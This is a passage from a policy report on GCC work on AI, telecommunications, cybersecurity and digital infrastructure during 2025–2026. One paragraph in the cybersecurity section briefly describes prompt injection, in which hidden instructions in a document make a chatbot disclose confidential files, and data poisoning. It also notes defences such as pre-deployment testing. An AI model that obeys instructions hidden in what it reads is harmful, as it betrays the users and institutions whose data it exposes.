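The guidance is voluntary, which has drawn criticism. Albous and colleagues warn of uneven enforcement and of "ethicswashing", in which a government or company announces ethical principles but does little to enforce them. They compare the Gulf approach with the European Union's AI Act, which places heavier requirements on riskier uses of AI and works alongside binding laws on data protection and online services.

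The study is based on documents, so it is better evidence of how the Gulf states regulate than of what their regulation achieves. Strategy documents cannot show whether light rules sped up innovation or whether a ministry ignored the principles it had endorsed. Researchers would need to compare AI projects, including how long approval took, what tests officials ran and what happened after a complaint.

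The lack of enforcement probably matters most for private companies, because no one can order a bank or an app developer to follow a guiding text unless a law or contract allows it. Within government, a superior can give officials that order, as Bahrain's attorney general did with his prosecutors.

Albudaiwi partly agrees with the critics. At a forum on AI legislation in Abu Dhabi, he named the lack of unified legislative standards as a challenge, ahead of data protection and the use of AI for harmful activities or cyberattacks. According to the GCC, he also said that prudent legislation was not an obstacle to progress. Legislation was a natural theme for that forum, and he did not propose a GCC law on AI. Unified standards could also mean six national laws with similar requirements.

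The GCC can apply a common law as guidance, which is an option between a manual and a binding law. According to the Oman Observer article, it extended the use of a common law on living aquatic resources "on a guiding basis" until the end of 2025. An AI law could start the same way, with the states trying one set of definitions and duties before deciding whether to make it compulsory. They would learn much more from the trial if each government reported which articles it had applied and what had gone wrong.

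## Telecommunications, cybersecurity and high-level statements on AI

Outside the Digital Government Committee, GCC ministers and officials have made many more statements than decisions about AI. Their speeches cover shared computing power, data centres and economic growth, while their decisions in 2025 and 2026 mostly concerned telecommunications rules, cyber threats and keeping networks running.

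### The telecommunications ministers in 2025

The Telecommunications Committee held its 29th meeting in Kuwait on Wednesday 8 October 2025, according to the GCC. The Saudi communications ministry's account, *Communications Minister Stresses Importance of Gulf Integration in Technology, AI* (2025), is dated 10/09/2025 (9 October in the American order), probably the day the ministry published it. The ministry's notice of talks on the sidelines of the meetings, *Communications Minister Meets with His Bahraini Counterpart* (2025), is dated 10/08/2025.

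The Saudi minister, Abdullah Alswaha, told the meeting that the GCC states had a "golden opportunity" to integrate their digital sectors and form partnerships in AI. He put the size of the Gulf economy at about $2.3 trillion, or 2% of the world economy and half of the Arab world's. He also said that Saudi Arabia was moving towards building and exporting technology and AI. Integration and exporting could conflict, because an exporter wants its neighbours as customers, and they may prefer to build their own systems.

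The ministry's account of the speech contains no joint project or deadline. The ministers' agenda was more routine. They reviewed progress on earlier decisions and the results of their undersecretaries' meeting in Doha that September, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Bahrain Reaffirms Commitment to Regional Digital Cooperation*. The main topics were digital infrastructure, postal and logistics services, and more uniform regulation to reduce costs. The Kuwaiti chair, Omar Al-Omar, urged members to adapt quickly to changes in the sector, MEA Tech Watch reported.

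The closest thing to a follow-up on AI was a discussion between Alswaha and Bahrain's telecommunications minister about wider partnerships in AI and entrepreneurship, which their two governments could pursue without a GCC decision.

### The partnership with the Digital Cooperation Organization

The telecommunications and digital government ministers also held their joint session with the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) in Kuwait that week. The session could have been on 8 October, when both committees met, or on 9 October, the dateline of MEA Tech Watch's report.

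The partnership dates from a memorandum of understanding the two organisations signed in 2021. The DCO began in Riyadh, but it has members outside the Gulf. Kuwait chaired its council in 2025 and Pakistan took over for 2026. Alswaha called the DCO the largest international organisation specialising in the digital economy and AI.

At the joint session, Albudaiwi listed what the partnership had done. Much of it consisted of meetings:

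- nine roundtables in 2023 and 2024, at which policymakers and experts from the GCC countries discussed obstacles to the digital economy
- an event for ministers, ambassadors and others at the GCC Secretariat in December 2024, with more than 120 participants
- a session in August 2025 to review the results of the roundtables, with more than 80 participants

He gave a fuller list of written results at the DCO's General Assembly in Kuwait City on 5 February 2026, according to the GCC General Secretariat (2026). The list included regulatory frameworks for information and communications technology, a framework for women's empowerment in the sector and another for managing electronic waste. He did not name a joint text on AI, although the two organisations' cooperation programme covers AI ethics.

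Attendance figures are poor evidence that the partnership changed policy. Better evidence would be a GCC committee adopting a text that the DCO helped write, or a government changing a rule because of such a text. The programme provides for policy tools and reports, which could lead to either outcome.

### The Saudi proposal of October 2026

The Telecommunications Committee held its 30th meeting in Bahrain on 18 October 2026, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia urges GCC to integrate digital networks, computing power* (2026). In his speech there, Alswaha was more specific than he had been a year earlier. He said the Gulf should work as a single system in data, computing, cloud services and AI, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Madina.

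He announced that Saudi Arabia had sent the Secretariat General and Bahrain, which holds the GCC's presidency, a proposal for a permanent digital link. The model is the GCC's electricity grid, through which a member state that is short of power can draw on its neighbours. With a digital link, a country that lost its undersea cables, for instance, could send its internet traffic through another's.

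Saudi Arabia has already been providing some of this capacity on its own, and the proposal would turn that help into a shared system. Alswaha said the country had added more than 8.4 terabits per second of international capacity to help keep data moving in the GCC states, an increase of about 80% that brought the total to 18 terabits per second. (These figures are slightly inconsistent, since adding 8.4 to reach 18 would be a rise of nearly 88%.)

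He also called for the states to pool energy and computing power while each kept sovereignty over its data. Saudi Arabia, he said, had made sites and 14 gigawatts of electrical capacity available for data centres serving the kingdom, the GCC and the wider world. That figure reflects ambition more than existing computing power. It is about 30 times Saudi Arabia's data centre capacity in 2026, which Arab News put at just over 467 megawatts, up from 68 megawatts in 2021.

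Sharing computers is legally harder than sharing electricity because the computers may hold another country's data. Suppose a Kuwaiti hospital sends patients' scans to a Saudi data centre, where an AI system looks for tumours. Kuwait would want its own privacy law to keep protecting the scans and to know whether a Saudi court or ministry could demand them. Alswaha acknowledged the problem by promising to preserve data sovereignty, but the states would still have to agree on whose law applies and who can inspect the data centre.

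He also asked for open markets and common standards for Gulf companies. This may be the easiest part to start on, because regulators could recognise each other's technical tests without building anything. A small AI company in Oman could then sell the same product in all six countries without repeating the tests in each.

The ministers did not adopt the Saudi proposal that day, as far as the official accounts show. According to a report from Qatar's state news agency, carried by the Qatari newspaper Al-Arab, they approved recommendations from their undersecretaries' meeting of 27 September. The topics listed were telecommunications legislation, internet applications and services, roaming, space and post, but not AI. The ministers also followed up on the action plan for the telecommunications sector and reviewed its performance.

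The item on internet applications could still matter for AI, because any common rules that define these applications broadly would cover chatbots. But rules written with messaging or video apps in mind would probably deal much more with licensing and network costs than with whether a chatbot's answers are safe or accurate.

### The cybersecurity strategy

The Cybersecurity Committee has made more formal decisions. The head of Kuwait's National Cybersecurity Center, Abeer Al-Awadi, chaired its fourth meeting, in Kuwait City. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported on 9 September 2025 that the committee had approved:

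- a plan for carrying out the Gulf cybersecurity strategy for 2024–2028
- a framework for the GCC states' international cooperation on cybersecurity
- rules for sharing information through a joint platform on cyber threats

It also launched a podcast and approved the minutes of its executive committee and subcommittees.

The plan came in September 2025, more than a third of the way through the strategy's five-year term, which left the states a little over three years to carry it out. Some work had presumably begun earlier, since the threat platform needed sharing rules only if the states were already building or using it.

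Okaz's list of decisions does not mention AI. General cybersecurity measures still protect AI systems to some extent, because AI systems run on ordinary servers and networks. For example, an intruder who steals an administrator's password can shut down a ministry's chatbot as easily as its website.

AI also creates weaknesses that ordinary security measures may miss, because an attacker may not need to break into a server. An attacker can hide instructions in a document so that a chatbot reading it discloses confidential files, or plant false examples in the data from which a system learns. If Bahrain found such a document, it could warn Oman through the threat platform, which would help if both governments used the same chatbot. Preventing the attack would take further steps, such as testing AI systems before governments use them and limiting which files the systems can open, but the reported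 decisions do not require these steps.

### Iranian attacks and digital infrastructure

In 2026 the committees also had to deal with physical attacks. On 30 March, officials on the GCC's committee for telecommunications legislation and regulation met by video to discuss the state of telecommunications infrastructure "in light of ongoing Iranian attacks on GCC countries", according to *Bahrain Chairs GCC Telecommunications Legislation and Regulation Committee Meeting* (2026), from Bahrain's Ministry of Transportation and Telecommunications. They reviewed how well the states and network operators were prepared and approved measures to keep services running during a crisis.

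A committee of officials, rather than the ministers, made this decision while the attacks were still going on. The most prominent ministerial statements came seven months later, around the Digital Government Committee's meeting in Manama.

On 28 October, the day before that meeting, Bahrain's interior minister, Shaikh Rashid bin Abdullah Al Khalifa, spoke at the ceremony for the GCC's digital government award. Akhbar Al Khaleej reported that he called protecting critical infrastructure and data centres a decisive part of security, especially after the attacks on the region. He argued that the states needed to work together and coordinate quickly because technology and AI now cross borders.

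Al Hassan, who chaired the Manama meeting, said more explicitly that Iran's targeting of data centres and internet lines confirmed that the security of digital infrastructure was an integral part of the security system. Akhbar Al Khaleej reported the remark in its headline, which does not identify any site or date. Al Hassan was speaking for a government on one side of the conflict, so his remark is better evidence of how the attacks influenced Gulf policy than of what Iran damaged.

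The attacks also expose a gap between the digital committees, since no single one controls everything needed to protect against drones and severed cables. That protection depends on air defence, spare network routes and copies of data in other places, and a platform for sharing information about malicious software adds little to it. The telecommunications officials could approve continuity plans for operators, but a ministry would have to decide for itself whether to keep a second copy of its records abroad.

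This experience probably influenced the Saudi proposal. Alswaha spoke of moving from "digital resilience" to leadership in AI, and presented the extra network capacity as a way to keep data moving across the GCC. Shared computing could help in a future attack if governments kept copies of important systems in several countries. But if they mainly moved their systems to a few large sites in Saudi Arabia, the loss of one site could disrupt services in several countries.

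### Foreign ministers and heads of state

The GCC's higher bodies can give joint projects more force than a speech in a specialised committee can. According to the GCC General Secretariat (2026), the heads of state issued directives on joint projects at a consultative meeting in Jeddah on 28 April 2026. About seven weeks later, on 17 June, the ministers of transport and communications held an extraordinary meeting to discuss carrying out the directives in their field.

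AI had a much smaller part in the Ministerial Council's communiqué, issued in Mecca on 6 March 2025. The foreign ministers congratulated the UAE on the World Governments Summit in Dubai, an annual conference on public administration, and mentioned AI among the trends discussed there (GCC General Secretariat, 2025). They also praised Saudi Arabia for hosting the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on internet policy. Neither statement committed any government to action on AI.

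According to a headline in the Omani newspaper Shabiba, the foreign ministers' meeting in Manama in October 2026 covered faster work on water and electricity links and larger strategic reserves. A digital link would fit well with those projects. It would also require money and agreements between governments, so it would probably need the Supreme Council's approval.

The six states also sometimes make joint statements abroad. Qatar's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Hind Abdulrahman Al Muftah, spoke for them at the 56th session of the UN Human Rights Council in 2024. Zawya's *GCC reaffirms commitment to advancing digital technology laws, legislations, policies* reports that she reaffirmed their commitment to developing national and regional laws and policies on digital technology, including e-commerce, intellectual property and cybersecurity. She also supported giving UN human rights bodies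 more resources to advise countries. Her condition was that the advice be based on the needs of the country asking for help, which leaves each government in control of how much outside advice affects its technology laws.

### The Secretary General's economic figures

In his February 2026 speech to the DCO, Albudaiwi also forecast that AI would add about $150 billion to the GCC economy and that its annual contribution would reach $260 billion by 2030. The GCC General Secretariat's account of the speech gives no source for either figure and no time period for the first.

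Whether the two figures are consistent depends on the period the $150 billion covers, which is not stated. If it is also an annual amount, for a year around 2026, the contribution would have to grow by nearly 15% a year to reach $260 billion in 2030, which is fast but possible. If it is a total for all the years to 2030, the figures contradict each other, because the contribution in 2030 alone would exceed the total.

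Even the consistent reading is ambitious. $260 billion is about 11% of the $2.3 trillion economy that Alswaha described, though the share would be somewhat lower in 2030 if the economy had grown by then. The definition of AI's contribution is also unclear. A forecast could include only the sales of AI companies and data centres, or it could add the time that banks, hospitals and oil companies save by using AI. The second method gives a much larger number and depends heavily on assumptions about how quickly organisations change the way they work.

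The forecasts are also a poor guide to the value of joint policy. Albudaiwi presented them alongside the member states' national strategies and investments, and most of the gains could come without any GCC decision. An estimate of what cooperation adds would have to compare how the six countries would do separately and how they would do if they shared networks, computing power and technical standards.
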